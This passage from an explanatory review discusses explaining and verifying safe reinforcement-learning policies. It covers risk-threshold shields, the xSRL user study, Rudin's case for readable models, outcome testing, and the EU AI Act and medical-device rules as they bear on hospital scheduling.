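Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and risk(s′) is the probability of breaking the rule from s′ if the system always takes the safest action. Suppose an action has a 0.9 probability of leading to a state with a risk of 0 and a 0.1 probability of leading to a state with a risk of 0.6. The action's risk is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so a shield with a threshold of 0.075 would allow it.

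The method then sorts states into four categories. In a *safe* state, every action is below the threshold. In a *critical* state, only some are. In a *dangerous* state, none are, and the shield allows only the least risky one. In an *unsafe* state, the system has already broken the rule.

People can ask for three levels of explanation. In the paper's example, a car is four metres from an obstacle, and its operator wants to know why it is not allowed to keep its speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between three and ten metres. The second shows that only braking is allowed at less than five metres. The third shows that if the car kept its speed, it would be two metres from the obstacle after the next step, when even braking would be too late.

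Splitting the explanation made the trees smaller, though not always by much:

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first-level tree | Average nodes in a second-level tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, changing speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, changing speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
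| Aircraft taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree instead of a table. The extra levels help most in the harder driving tasks. Anyone checking the entire shield would have to read many second-level trees.

The first-level tree classifies every state in the model correctly, so it is more faithful than most added explanations. But it explains only what the shield allows, so if three actions are safe, the operator still can't tell why the network picked one of them. The guarantee also depends on the model, and the threshold applies to one action at a time, so repeated risks can add up. An action with a 5% chance of disaster would pass a threshold of 7.5% every time, and taking it ten times would bring the total risk to about 40%. Rieder and colleagues avoid this in the driving and taxiing tasks by setting the threshold to zero. That would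 rarely be possible on a labour ward, because even waiting carries some risk.

The researchers measured readability by counting the trees' nodes and did not test the trees with people. They plan a user study and may use generative AI to put the explanations in plain language for non-specialists.

### Could people tell which agent was safer?

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested safety explanations on 270 people. The policies steered a simulated agent past obstacles to a goal. The researchers attacked the agent by forcing it to take harmful actions in risky states, then added one of three safety mechanisms. Participants watched videos of the agent succeeding normally, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with the safety mechanism.

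Each participant received one of three explanations. The first gave only numerical estimates of future reward and risk for selected states. The second was a graph that grouped similar states and showed how the agent moved between them. The third, xSRL, added the two estimates to the graph. Participants then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would succeed.

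| Explanation | Correct, unprotected agent | Correct, protected agent | Picked the safer agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers only | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| Graph with numbers (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

The last column averages the results for the three safety mechanisms. The evidence is weak for Shefin and colleagues' conclusion that combining the graph and the numbers worked best. For the unprotected agent, where understanding the danger matters most, adding the numbers did not improve on the graph alone. For the protected agent, the 3.7-point advantage amounts to about 10 answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. The graph itself probably helped, at least with the unprotected agent.

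People may also have picked the safer agent without using the explanations, since they had watched one agent fail and the other succeed. A group that saw only the videos would have shown how much the explanations contributed.

The graphs were not very faithful either. They predicted the agent's action correctly between 32% and 63% of the time, depending on the agent, and the typical error in their risk estimates was between 33% and 63%. xSRL uses the same kind of risk estimate to decide when its shield should intervene. Because these estimates are learned from experience, the shield can reduce accidents but can't be proven to prevent them.

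### Rudin's case for readable models

The best-known argument for using readable models is based on the low fidelity of explanations added to other models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an added explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the original model. If an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, the user can't tell which times those are.

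An explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simpler model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

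Rudin also thinks complicated models make human error more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. If the model needed only two facts, about 2% would. Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. A judge could also see from those rules that the model ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and allow for that omission. But the apartment experiments suggest that people who can see a model's workings may still overlook what it leaves out.

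Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data made up of meaningful facts. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions far more than changing methods did.

Rudin's argument mostly concerns single predictions, so it applies only partly to learned policies. Their errors can build up, and they can lose much of their reward when discretised, as in lunar lander. Rudin concedes that some high-stakes uses might need an opaque model but says she has not yet encountered one. For scheduling, someone has to test whether a readable policy performs as well as an opaque one, and the answer may differ between wards.

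### The case for testing outcomes

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) agree with Rudin that added explanations are unreliable but draw a different conclusion. They doubt that current methods can justify trust in a decision about an individual patient or reveal bias. They recommend testing a system thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals, and warn against requiring explanations.

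Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, and say explicitly that their warning concerns explanations added to opaque models. It therefore applies to a tree that only approximates a network, but not to a tree that makes the decisions itself. It also applies to much of medicine, where added explanations are still the most common kind in clinical use, according to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a more recent review, describes the same weaknesses, including unstable explanations and too little testing in clinics.

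Some objections do apply to readable models. *To explain or not to explain?* reviews the argument that doctors care more about whether a system works than about how it reaches its answers, and cites evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. It also warns that doctors may mistake a correlation for a cause. A nurse could make this mistake with a decision tree as easily as with a list of influential facts. If the tree tests whether a patient is in room 4, she may assume that the room itself matters, when the ward might just put its most serious cases there.

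Testing outcomes can also miss rare failures unless the tests are very large. If a policy makes 3,000 decisions without a serious mistake, a hospital can be about 95% confident that serious mistakes occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions, provided the test cases resemble the real ones. But a busy ward could make 3,000 decisions quickly, so even a policy that passed this test could make a serious mistake every few weeks. The tree for simplified Pong passed its tests but had a fault that only the solver found.

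But a solver can't prove that patients will do better, because nobody can write down everything that affects them. Testing and proof therefore catch different failures. A hospital could use a solver to rule out forbidden actions, ask experienced nurses to look for missing facts, and then test the policy on the ward. Readability makes the first two steps easier, but the ward test is still necessary.

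### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

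Neither article requires a policy that people can read in full. A maker could try to comply by pairing an opaque network with good instructions. A readable tree would make it easier to show that users can interpret the output, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent automation bias.

Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour or personal traits. A policy that gives a job to the nearest nurse would probably fall outside this entry, but one that favours nurses who have worked fastest could fall within it. It is harder to say whether the entry covers the numbers in ω, because they describe the person whose scheduling style the tree imitates, not the workers who receive the tasks. Those numbers could still be sensitive. Paleja and colleagues warn that their method might reveal hidden characteristics that reflect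 badly on someone, and recommend asking for consent. Annex III also lists systems for emergency patient triage, and that entry might cover a policy that ranks patients by urgency.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A table by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, shows that the amendment postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies. These products could include some medical devices.

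Aviation guidance is more specific about the operator. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for explanations that are understandable, reliable, relevant, suitably detailed and given at the right time. Many user studies don't test the last condition, because they let participants read for as long as they like. The agency also distinguishes what an operator needs during a flight from what developers and accident investigators need.

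US regulators have not made readability a condition for medical devices. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that a substantial share of the AI devices the Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved used opaque models. But under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors and nurses doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. A readable policy could therefore receive less outside scrutiny than an opaque one, on the assumption that its users will catch its mistakes.
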